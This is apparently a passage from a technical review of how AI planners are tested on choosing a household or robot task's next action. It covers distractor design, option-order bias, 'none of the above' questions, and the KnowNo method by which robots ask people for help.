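The questions in *EgoTL* come from recordings of fifty volunteers who wore cameras while doing household tasks and said what they were about to do before doing it. A person might say that a chair is in the way, so they will move it first. Someone describing the video afterwards would probably mention only that the chair moved. Because the volunteers spoke their plans aloud, the answer key has a record of what they intended and why.

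The volunteers also had to put at least one unexpected obstacle in their own way, such as a bag in front of the fridge. These obstacles were used for scene-aware questions, in which the usual next step is wrong because something blocks it. The planner receives the task and a picture of the scene, and only one of the four options is physically possible and serves the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong options after people had reviewed its work on 100 sample questions and refined its instructions.

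| Model | Scene-aware action | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 34% |
| InternVL3 38B | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 32% |
| 7B model trained on *EgoTL* | 75% | 57% |

The 25% chance level can be misleading because some answers are more common than others. A program that ignores the video and always chooses the most common answer would get 42% of the next-action questions right (top row). GPT-5 scored well on the scene-aware questions but fell 10 percentage points short of this baseline on the next-action questions. Scores for choosing the next step can therefore depend heavily on what makes the choice hard, even when the videos come from the same homes.

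*EgoExo-Next* (2026) uses images instead of text as the answer options. After watching an action, the model has to pick which of four images shows how the scene will look afterwards. The best model averaged 44%, compared with 99% for people. These questions test prediction and involve no goal, but a planner that can't predict what actions lead to has little basis for choosing between them. Other benchmarks keep the text options and make the wrong ones harder to rule out. *EgoGapBench*, for example, includes actions that suit someone else in the scene.

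### Scores on EgoPlan-Bench

Early results on EgoPlan-Bench were close to guessing. Of the 28 models that Chen and colleagues tested, all but two scored between 26% and 32%, and the best, GPT-4V, reached 38%. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) reports much higher scores. It introduces a small vision-language model of the same name for robot planning, made by training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on questions about tasks, space and progress.

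| Model | Selection accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (early result) | 38.0% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.8% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.1% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1% | 0.60 |
| ACE-Brain-0.7 | 74.5% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.9% | 0.68 |

Newer models exist, including GPT-6.2 Astra, so the last row does not show the limit of what current models can do. The early score is only roughly comparable with the others because Chen and colleagues ranked the options by likelihood, while Wang and colleagues extracted each model's choice from its written response. The questions are nearly the same, with 3,343 in the recent test and 3,355 in the original validation set.

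ACE-Brain-0.7 came within 1.4 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra partly because it was trained on similar questions. Its training data include 3.7 million questions about how tasks unfold. In some, the model must pick the next step, with other steps of the same task as distractors. Some of the questions come from Epic-Kitchens and Ego4D, which also supply the test videos. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates of the test questions, but the remaining training data still share the test's style of video and narration.

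To measure how much the first-person video contributed, they trained two more models on a quarter of the collection, one with the first-person questions and one without. The model trained with them scored 72.7% on EgoPlan-Bench, and the other scored 58.7%. Their scores on five other benchmarks were within 1.6 points of each other. The model without first-person video also had a third less training data, but a general shortage of data would probably have lowered its scores on the other benchmarks too.

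Chen and colleagues had found something similar with a much weaker model, Video-LLaMA. After training on questions from Epic-Kitchens alone, it gained 27 points on test questions from Epic-Kitchens and about half as much, 14 points, on those from Ego4D, a different collection of videos. A robot's camera and kitchen may differ from the training videos much more than these two collections differ from each other.

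### Telling looking from guessing

A planner can answer a next-action question correctly without following the video. It may rely on the usual order of actions, such as opening a jar before taking something out, or recognise the current view as typical of a certain step. One way to test for this is to change the images while keeping the question and options the same.

Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B and with a version of it they had trained only on the 3.7 million task questions. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on EgoPlan-Bench compared with its score on the normal video.

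| Images given | What the model can still use | Qwen3.5-9B | After task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goal, options and general knowledge | −21.1 | −47.8 |
| First frame only | The scene at the start | −20.6 | −48.2 |
| Last frame only | The current view, without the history | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| All frames, shuffled | Every view, but not their order | −9.9 | −31.5 |

Without images, both models fell to within three percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing. They could therefore infer little about the answers from the question text alone, which is what Chen and colleagues intended when they took the distractors from the same goal.

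The other rows show that Qwen3.5-9B did almost as well with one frame as with the whole video, so its 48.8% came almost entirely from the current view. Shuffling the frames lowered its score more than removing the history did, probably because the question describes the last frame as the current view, and shuffling usually puts an older frame there. The trained model, by contrast, lost 12 points without the history and 32 when the frames were shuffled, so it was using the sequence of events.

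A large drop from a high score on the normal video is a good sign, because it means the model's correct answers depended on the information the tester removed. A small drop can mean that the model ignores the video or that the questions don't need it. On RoboFAC, a set of questions about robot failures, the trained model's score with only the first frame was within a point of its score with all the frames, so its scores there are poor evidence of whether it can follow a task over time.

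Wang and colleagues didn't run these controls on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Both score far higher than Qwen3.5-9B, but it is unknown how much of their accuracy depends on the history.

### The same question at two moments

Another test uses the same question at two points in one video. Wang and colleagues selected EgoPlan-Bench questions whose options included two consecutive steps, and stopped the video one second before each step began. The goal and the four options stay the same, but the right answer changes. In the soup video, the planner would choose from the same list before the person opens the microwave and again before they take the bowl. A planner that always gives the same answer to the same text can get at most one of the two right.

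They made 114 such pairs.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | After task training |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the earlier or later moment, scored singly | 47.4% and 42.1% | 68.4% and 71.1% |
| Right at both moments | 15.8% | 54.4% |

If Qwen3.5-9B's successes at the two moments were independent, it would get both right in 0.474 × 0.421 = 20% of pairs. It got both right less often than that, and got exactly one right in 66 of the 114 pairs. A model that often gives the same answer when the situation changes produces this pattern. The trained model got both right in 54% of pairs, above the 49% that independence would predict.

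With 114 pairs, sampling error alone could shift the trained model's result by about 9 percentage points in either direction, which is small compared with the gap of almost 39 points. Like other questions with recorded answer keys, the pairs can still contain ties.

In the Epic-Kitchens questions, wrong answers also show whether a planner chose a step that comes too early or too late, because nearly all the distractors are other steps from the same recording. When Qwen3.5-9B was wrong, it chose one of the three steps before the correct one 7.4 percentage points more often than if its errors were random. It tended to choose as though the task had barely started, and about half of its wrong answers matched the answer it gave when shown only the first frame.

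The strongest models made the opposite mistake. ACE-Brain-0.7, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 chose one of the three steps after the correct one 11 to 12 points more often than they would have if their errors were random. A planner that lags behind may have a robot open a microwave that is already open, which usually wastes an action. A planner that runs ahead may have the robot put a bowl into a microwave that is still closed. The robot may be unable to do that, or it may skip a step that only matters later.

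### Knowing the steps and knowing the current one

To choose the next action, a planner needs to know both what steps a task involves and which are complete. EgoPlan-Bench tests both together, but *Robobench* has separate questions for them. In one type, the planner lists all the steps (decomposition). In another, it names the next sub-task, given images of the work so far. In a third, it judges whether a particular step is complete.

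| Robobench questions, as Wang and colleagues posed them | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | ACE-Brain-0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 74.5 | 77.8 | 67.7 |
| Next sub-task | 34.7 | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| Step completion (yes or no) | 74.1 | 75.4 | 77.8 |

The models answered the decomposition and next sub-task questions in ordinary language rather than by multiple choice, and another language model graded their answers against a reference. Wang and colleagues removed the list of robot skills that the original benchmark provides, so these scores aren't comparable with earlier Robobench results.

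The first two rows are also on different scales, because matching a long list and matching a single step are different grading tasks. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 74.5 and 34.7 therefore don't show that it is twice as good at writing plans as at naming the next step. The change in ranking is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 was 10 points ahead of ACE-Brain-0.7 on decomposition but 13 points behind on the next sub-task. A few unusual tasks don't explain this change, since one of the two larger models wrote the best plans in all seven task families with enough questions to compare, and ACE-Brain-0.7 was best at naming the next sub-task in six of them.

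Without the images, the model with task training alone lost only 1.5 points on decomposition, but 13 on the next sub-task and 25 on step completion. This supports the same distinction, since the model could write a reasonable plan from the instruction alone but needed the images to identify its current place in the plan.

A model can still choose the wrong next step when it is given the plan. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues supplied the reference plan as a numbered list and asked for the number of the next step, which also avoided the need to grade free text. The trained model chose correctly on 52% of 674 questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 18%, below the 33% it would have scored by always giving the most common number.

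The larger models didn't take this numbered test, so it can't show whether they had lost track of the task or had named reasonable steps that differed from the reference. Different models led on two other next-step tests. On 100 multiple-choice questions about recordings from AgiBot robots, ACE-Brain-0.7 scored 94%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 69%. ACE-Brain-0.7's training data included other AgiBot recordings, which may have helped. On LADDER, a benchmark for long robot tasks that scores whether the next step is valid, GPT-6 Astra led with 85%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 80% and ACE-Brain-0.7 with 77%. ACE-Brain-0.7's most common mistake on LADDER was choosing a step the robot had already completed.

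## How the wrong options change measured accuracy

Selection accuracy depends on the distractors (the wrong options) as well as on the planner. In the soup kitchen example, a planner that would never choose "water the plants" over "open the microwave" may choose "take the bowl" over it. A tester can change the score by swapping one distractor for the other, even if the planner, the kitchen and the right answer stay the same.

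### A formula for longer lists

Suppose a planner prefers the right action to every wrong one by the same fixed amount, *d*. If the list has *N* options, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = e^d / (e^d + N − 1)

With one distractor, the planner picks the right action e^d times as often as the wrong one. If d = 3, that is about 20 times as often, or 95% of the time. Each extra distractor lowers that percentage.

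Correcting for chance does not remove this effect, because the correction assumes a different kind of planner, one that either knows the answer or guesses. The table compares the two kinds, which both score 87% with four options.

| Options | Fixed preference, d = 3 | Knows 83% of answers, guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 87% | 87% |
| 10 | 69% | 84% |
| 50 | 29% | 83% |

A planner that scores 87% with four options could therefore score either 29% or 83% on a list of 50. Only a test with lists of different lengths can show which figure is closer to its actual accuracy.

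The formula also assumes that all distractors are equally attractive. If they differ, and dᵢ is the planner's preference for the right action over distractor *i*, accuracy becomes

accuracy = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−dᵢ))

An ordinary distractor with d = 3 adds 0.05 to the sum. A tempting one with d = 0.5 adds 0.61, as much as 12 ordinary ones. Replacing one of the three ordinary distractors with a tempting one would lower accuracy on the four-option list from 87% to 59%. Adding 46 absurd options with d = 8 to the original list would lower accuracy only to 86%.

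### Actions that belong to someone else

*EgoGapBench* deliberately includes tempting wrong options in its questions about what the person behind the camera should do. It has 1,000 questions about 440 ordinary photographs of people doing things together. The photographs don't show the photographer's hands or feet, so a model has to work out the photographer's role from the photographer's position.

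Most of the wrong options are singleton actions, which only one person in the scene can do at a time. In a view from behind home plate at a baseball game, the right answer is to lean forward and judge the pitch as the umpire. Two of the wrong options are to bat and to crouch with a glove ready, which are clearly mistakes because other people already have those roles. Copying someone else would be less clearly wrong in a kitchen, where two people can chop vegetables at once.

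In 618 of the questions, both distractors copy another person's action. The other 382 add an off-vantage option, an action that requires standing somewhere else, such as watching the batter from deep in the grass.

| | All questions | Right action is active | Right action is passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 50.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 39.2% | 27.8% | 60.3% |
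| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 12.9% | 52.3% |
| Guessing | 30.2% | 30.1% | 30.2% |

The human score comes from a single annotator who answered 200 of the questions. GPT-5.4 nearly matched that score when the right action was passive, such as watching or listening, but got only half the questions right when the right action was active. This may be because the distractors describe what other people are visibly doing, so a passive answer stands out from them more than an active one does.

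GPT-4o scored below chance because the distractors drew it away from the right answer. On the four-option questions, it picked one of the two copied actions 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 picked a copied action 21.5% of the time and the off-vantage option 12.8% of the time, so it chose each copied action slightly less often, on average, than the off-vantage option. It still made many mistakes, but they did not show a preference for copied actions.

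Some of the low scores come from how models interpret the question. When the developers added an instruction not to choose an action that another person was performing, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 29% to 57%. Training it on similar questions raised its accuracy to 75% but changed the kinds of errors it made. On four-option questions, its rate of copying another person's action fell from 69% to 15%, while its rate of off-vantage errors rose from 6% to 23%. After training, it scored 83% on three-option questions and 62% on four-option ones. A test whose wrong options were all copied actions would not have revealed the off-vantage errors, its largest remaining weakness.

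The developers also ran an experiment that changed only one option in each question. They took 543 questions from EgoNormia, a test of socially appropriate actions in first-person video, using only scenes with another person present. Each question had five options, the last being "none of the above". The developers replaced that option with either an action from a random video or one seen in the same scene.

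| Fifth option | Gemini-3-Flash: accuracy | Chose fifth option | GPT-4o: accuracy | Chose fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 66.9% | 2.6% | 56.7% | 11.0% |
| Action from a random video | 62.6% | 9.8% | 57.5% | 10.1% |
| Action seen in the scene | 32.4% | 51.6% | 42.4% | 35.0% |

As the fifth option, the action seen in the scene cut Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy by about half, while the random action had little effect. In the formula, the model's preference for the right action over the fifth option fell from about 1.9 to −0.5. Some of this fall may be due to the answer key. A program selected the questions and did not ensure that only one person could perform the action, so another person's action may sometimes have been reasonable for the camera wearer too.

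### Distractors that give the answer away

Weak distractors can raise scores. *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MV-RoboBench, a set of 1,708 five-option questions about scenes filmed by several robot cameras. In the action-planning questions, each option is a sequence of directions for the gripper. In one question about pouring water from a kettle on a table, a wrong option has the robot grasp the kettle and then lower it. A model can reject that option without looking at the picture.

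GPT-4-turbo got 41.7% of the action-planning questions right without any images, while GPT-4o scored 33.3% with them. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. A planner that used the text to rule out two or three options and then guessed among the rest would score about as well as GPT-4-turbo, so these questions have fewer than five plausible options.

A baseline without images is therefore more informative than the number of options. This baseline also shows the advantage of EgoPlan-Bench's same-goal distractors, since the models tested without images scored close to 25% on that benchmark. Feng and colleagues' questions can still separate strong planners from weak ones, as GPT-5 scored 79.4% on action planning and people scored 86.3%, but a model that scores 45% has shown little ability to use the camera images.

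### From 5 options to 640

The best evidence on long lists comes from text-only tasks. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of 5 to 160 options with exactly one correct. The tasks included finding the passage relevant to a question and choosing a medical diagnosis. Accuracy fell on every task as the lists grew.

The next table shows results on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, the passage task. The middle column shows the result of applying the fixed-preference formula to each model's five-option score.

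| Model | 5 options | 160 options, from the formula | 160 options, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 16% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 34% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 78% | 91.2% |

All three models did better than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that many of the added passages were plainly irrelevant, so the models rarely chose them. Another is that questions vary in difficulty. A model that finds most questions very easy and a few very hard will lose less accuracy on a long list than one that finds them all moderately easy.

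On the harder diagnosis task, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 85% with five options to 9% with 160, close to the 12% given by the formula. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell much less over the same range, from 98.5% to 77.5%, but dropped to 49% with 640 options.

To find the cause, Lin and colleagues measured the gap between the models' scores for the right answer and for the strongest distractor. If all distractors were equally attractive and the preference were fixed, this gap would stay the same however long the list was. On HotpotQA, it shrank for all three models as the list grew from 5 to 160 options. Averaged per token, it fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini, so Phi-4-mini ended up scoring the strongest distractor higher than the right answer.

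Lin and colleagues attribute most of this shrinkage to the model's falling confidence in the right answer, because that answer's score dropped much more than the strongest distractor's. Some shrinkage would happen even if the model compared all the options in the same way, because the strongest of 159 distractors is likely to be a better match than the strongest of four.

A longer list of options also lengthens the prompt, which could itself lower accuracy. To test this, Lin and colleagues kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, accuracy changed by an average of −0.4 to +6.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On the diagnosis task, it fell by an average of 2.5 to 6.5 points. The added length lowered accuracy on one task, but by far less than adding options did.

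The models also chose options near the start of the list disproportionately often. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list and Qwen3-30B made 46%, although the right answers were spread evenly. The bias persisted when Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, so it came from an option's position rather than its number. When they inserted the right answer later in the list, it was less likely to displace a distractor that the model already favoured. A planner that scores its skills one at a time, as SayCan did, doesn't read a list, so it can't have this bias.

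Lin and colleagues tried two ways of restructuring the choice. In staged comparison, the model picks a winner from each small group, and the winners compete in further rounds. In the other method, the model sees the full list in several shuffled orders, picks an option each time, and then chooses among its picks. They report gains of roughly 20 percentage points with 160 options on both HotpotQA and the diagnosis task.

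| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA, 160 options | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 s |
| Staged comparison | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 s |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 s |

The result for shuffled orders is uncertain. When Lin and colleagues repeated that method with five random seeds, on what appears to be the same model, task and list length, average accuracy was 54.4%, lower than with one pass. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. The evidence for staged comparison is more consistent, but if the right action loses in an early group, it is eliminated from later ones.

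The fixed-preference formula also predicts that choosing in two rounds improves accuracy. With d = 3, a planner choosing from 160 options at once would be right 11% of the time. Suppose it instead picked one option from each of 16 groups of ten, then chose among those 16. It would pick the right action from its group 69% of the time and, when it did, choose that action in the second round 57% of the time, for an overall accuracy of about 40%. This assumes that errors in the two rounds are independent, but a planner that strongly favours one distractor will probably make the same mistake in both.

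### Actions that are nearly right

Long lists of options usually contain more near misses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of wrong options from the effect of their kind. Wu and Lim (2026) varied the two independently in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*. They tested Jev, a model that returns a choice from a fixed list without generating text, on decisions made by software agents. Jev is not a language-model planner, so the results apply to planners only by analogy.

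Wu and Lim define the nearness of a wrong action as the number of facts that would have to change to make it right. In the soup kitchen, putting the bowl in the microwave is two changes away, because the robot would have to be holding the bowl and the microwave would have to be open. They used lists of 10, 25 and 50 actions and four levels of nearness, for 1,440 decisions in total.

| Near distractors in the list | 10 actions | 25 actions | 50 actions |
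|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 87% | 84% |
| One, two changes away | 92% | 86% | 82% |
| One, one change away | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Two, one change away | 85% | 82% | 80% |

Going from 10 to 50 actions lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 11.3). Going from no near distractors to two that were one change away lowered it by 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.9). The loss from longer lists was again smaller than the fixed-preference formula predicts. Starting from 93% with 10 actions, the formula predicts 71% with 50, but Wu and Lim measured 84%.

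Of 208 errors, 192 concerned whether the agent had enough permission or information to act, and the other 16 concerned whether a task was complete. Jev made no errors in 720 decisions about ordinary tool selection, retrieving information and workflow. When Wu and Lim left out the decisions about risk, the estimated loss of accuracy from a longer list fell to 2.7 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

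The experiment also shows that similar wording does not reliably identify near distractors. Wu and Lim used a language model's numerical representations of the actions to measure how similar each distractor was to the right action. More than a fifth of the far distractors were more similar to the right action than a typical near one was. "Open the microwave" and "open the drawer" are worded similarly, but a tester has to know the state of the kitchen to tell which distractors are nearly right.

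### The order of the options

Reordering the options changes many models' choices, even though the question and answers stay the same. In *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three open vision-language models on three video benchmarks, one of them made from first-person video. They tested 4,500 model-question pairs, each with the options in ten different orders. In 54% of the pairs, the model did not always choose the same option.

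On any one benchmark, a model's overall accuracy varied by at most 5.8 percentage points across the ten orders, because the answers it lost in one order roughly balanced those it gained. But 39% of the answers that were correct in one order were wrong in at least one other. Even small changes in score can matter when models are close. On two of the three benchmarks, two models ranked the same way in nine of the orders and the opposite way in the tenth.

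A preference for particular letters explains only a little of why answers change with the order of the options. When Zhu and colleagues removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, the share of questions whose answers changed fell only from 53% to 49%, in a sample of 100. Uncertainty is a better predictor. On the fifth of questions where a model's top two options were closest in probability, 90% of answers changed with the order, compared with 49% on the rest. Removing the video raised the rate for one model from 50% to 80%.

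Letter preferences can still matter on hard questions. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared easy and hard questions and found that LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an older model, chose A nearly three times as often as expected on the hard ones. The correct answer to the soup question is A, so a model with that preference would get it right without knowing anything about microwaves.

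Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate how often answers change from where they go. They ask each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appears once under each letter. A model that always chooses the same option then uses each letter equally often. Only questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven, which leads to an exact identity:

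letter bias = flip rate × positional skew

Letter bias is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes. Positional skew is calculated like letter bias, but only on the questions whose chosen option changes.

Suppose model X changes its answer on 20% of four-option questions and gives 40% of those answers to A and 20% to each of the other letters. The skew is 0.087, so the letter bias is 0.017. Model Y changes its answer on 10% of questions but gives 55% of those answers to A and 15% to each of the others. Its skew is 0.173, and its letter bias is also 0.017. A tester who reported only the letter bias would conclude that the two models were equally affected, although X changes its answer on twice as many questions.

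Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 models on 12 text-only benchmarks. Adjusting for a model's favourite letters mainly reduced the skew towards those letters, and almost as many answers still changed with the order of the options. Asking each question in one order and its reverse, then combining the probabilities, removed about a third of these changes. On some of those questions the model then chose the same wrong option every time. Consistency therefore has to be reported alongside accuracy, because a planner that always takes the bowl first has a flip rate of zero even when another action is better.

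### "None of the above"

Like BEAR, other benchmarks use "none of the above" to test whether a planner can reject a list of wrong options. Feng and colleagues replaced the right answer with that phrase in seven of MV-RoboBench's eight question types. GPT-5's accuracy on those seven types fell from 56.7% to 13.4%. On action planning it fell from 79.4% to 23.0%, so the model usually chose a sequence of movements that would fail instead of answering that none would work.

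In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on EgoSchema, a first-person video benchmark. They also tested whether models would notice that the correct answer was missing when the list had no "none of the above" option and the prompt didn't mention that it might be missing.

| Model | Right answer on the list | Chose "none of the above" when correct | Noticed without a prompt |
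|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 60.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 74.6% | 21.0% | 1.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 79.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Of these four models, InternVL3 had the highest ordinary accuracy but the lowest score when the right answer was missing. So testers can't infer from ordinary accuracy whether a robot will decline a list with no right answer.

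On another video benchmark, asking Qwen3-VL to check each option in turn raised its rate of choosing "none of the above" when that was the correct answer from 17% to 48%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 percentage points and lengthened the average answer from 8 tokens to more than 1,000, which would slow a robot down at every step. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at rejecting a list with no correct option.

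In text-only tests, the effect of including "none of the above" depends on whether it is the correct answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 language models on exam questions. Accuracy typically fell by 30–50% when the phrase replaced the right answer, but stayed near the original level when it replaced a distractor. The option's wording also affected accuracy. GPT-4o mini scored 38% with "Answer not found" and 49% with a statement that none of the options were correct. People also find such questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%.

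"None of the above" can be a weak distractor when it is never correct. In the EgoNormia experiment, Gemini-3-Flash chose it only 2.6% of the time and chose a random action 9.8% of the time, so for that model the five-option test was close to a four-option one.

How often the phrase is correct also affects the score. If GPT-5 kept its accuracy of 56.7% on ordinary questions and 13.4% on those with the right answer missing, it would score 55% on a test where 5% of the questions lacked the right answer, and 46% on one where 25% did.

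Removing the right answer can also make another option correct. Feng and colleagues left out their eighth question type, which asks for the nearest or farthest object, because removing the nearest object makes the second-nearest correct. Next-action questions can have the same problem. Without "open the microwave", the best option on the soup list is to open a drawer, which doesn't help. "None of the above" is correct only if the question asks for an action that advances the task, so the tester has to state whether the question asks for that or for the best action listed.

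### What makes two scores comparable

Two benchmarks can both report 70% on four-option questions and still be measuring very different things. To compare their scores, a reader needs to know how each developer built the candidate sets:

- **List length.** If it varies, the developer should give accuracy at each length, since an average depends on the mix.
- **Source of the distractors.** They might be other steps of the same task, actions of other people in the scene, impossible actions or a language model's inventions. Accuracy and errors for each kind are more useful than a single total.
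- **Score without images.** This shows how much a model can infer from the wording of the options.
- **Order.** The developer should say where the right answers appear, whether the order was random, how many orders each model saw and how often its choice changed.
- **Missing answers.** The developer should give the share of questions whose answer is "none of the above", its exact wording and a separate score for those questions.

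The developer should also publish the lists of options, in the order given to the models, with each model's choice on every question. Other researchers could then remove a faulty distractor or test a new model on identical lists. If they removed a distractor, they would need to rerun the question on any model that had chosen it.

If two benchmarks use different lists of options, running one model on both gives a rough idea of which is harder. The difference in its scores can't be used to convert other models' scores, because distractors affect models differently. In the EgoNormia experiment, replacing a random distractor with an action seen in the scene lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 15 for GPT-4o, so Gemini-3-Flash went from 5 points ahead of GPT-4o to 10 points behind.

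## When the planner writes its own options

In the tests described so far, somebody else supplied the list of options. A household robot may have no such list, so its planner has to write one before choosing. The planner may leave out every good action, or include several good ones without being able to tell which one the person wants.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a system called KnowNo. The planner writes candidate steps, and a threshold removes the implausible ones. If several remain, the robot asks a person for help. KnowNo sets the threshold using conformal prediction, which turns a model's confidence scores into sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate.

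### From an instruction to a short list

KnowNo gives a language model a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples, and prompts it to write four different next steps. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. KnowNo then prompts the model for the letter of the correct option and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as its confidence in that option.

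Because every answer is a single letter, long options are at no disadvantage. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot needed more help. In simulated tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length, it needed help in 100% of trials, compared with 79% when they scored letters.

One of their examples is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The confidences below are invented, and the threshold is 0.3.

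| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With the vaguer instruction, two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl to use. With the clearer instruction, only one option passes, so the robot carries it out. If the right action is missing from the list but "an option not listed here" passes, the person supplies the action.

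At most three options can pass a threshold of 0.3, because the confidences add up to 1. If the model gives all five options a confidence of 0.2, none passes, so the person has nothing to choose from and stops the robot.

### Setting the threshold

A confidence of 0.3 can mean different things for different models, so KnowNo sets the threshold using calibration cases, which are scenes and instructions for which a person has already marked the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases. Labeling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

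Each calibration case gets a score:

κ = 1 − confidence in the right option

A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence. KnowNo sorts the *N* scores from smallest to largest and, for an error target ε, takes the one in position

⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341

The brackets mean rounding up, and the numbers are for 400 cases and a 15% error target. If the 341st smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

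The right option in a new case also has a score, although the robot can't know it. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions when ranked with the calibration scores. The right option passes the threshold if its score is no higher than the 341st smallest calibration score, and the chance of that is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

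The 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets, but a robot normally keeps one. If that set contains unusually easy cases, the threshold will remove too many right options. Ren and colleagues therefore used a lower error target, chosen so that their set had a 99% chance of giving at least 85%. With 400 cases, the error target is about 11%, and the threshold is the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

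### Tasks with several steps

If the right option had an independent 85% chance of passing at each of five steps, it would pass at all five only 44% of the time. The steps are not independent either, because each action changes the situation the robot faces next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by its weakest step:

κ = 1 − lowest confidence in the right option at any step

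If the model's confidence in the right option is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 at three steps, the task's score is 0.6, which is one minus the lowest confidence. Sorting the task scores gives a single threshold, which the robot applies at every step. If the lowest confidence passes, the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task and the robot doesn't have to see later steps in advance. But one difficult step determines a task's score, which lowers the threshold and leads to more questions.

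### Results on robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. In an office kitchen, they gave a mobile robot instructions such as "Can you dispose of it?" after telling the robot that there was an apple and a bottle of water and that "it" was rotten. On a tabletop, a robot arm sorted three toy foods by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were in the prompt. They aimed for correct plans 85% of the time in the kitchen and 75% on the tabletop.

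| | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Tabletop, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Tabletop, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |

KnowNo met both planning targets. In the kitchen, fewer tasks succeeded than were planned correctly because the controller carried out the chosen action only about 86% of the time. Multiplying that rate by the 87% planning success rate gives 75%, close to the measured task success rate of 76%. On the tabletop, the controller failed once in 50 trials.

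In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in only 33% of trials, so at least 54 of the 87 percentage points came from trials in which a person answered a question. Without help, the model's first choice was right in 62% of trials, which suggests that the robot asked for help it didn't need in at least 29% of trials.

The planner asked for help even more often with a simpler method, which adds options from most to least confident until their combined confidence passes a set level. When Ren and colleagues tuned this method to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo, the planner asked for help in 81% of kitchen trials and at 72% of tabletop steps.

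The amount of help also depends on the instructions. In simulation, with the target at 85%, KnowNo triggered a request for help in 18% of trials when the instructions used unusual names for objects, and in 69% when they gave vague directions such as "next to".

### What the guarantee covers

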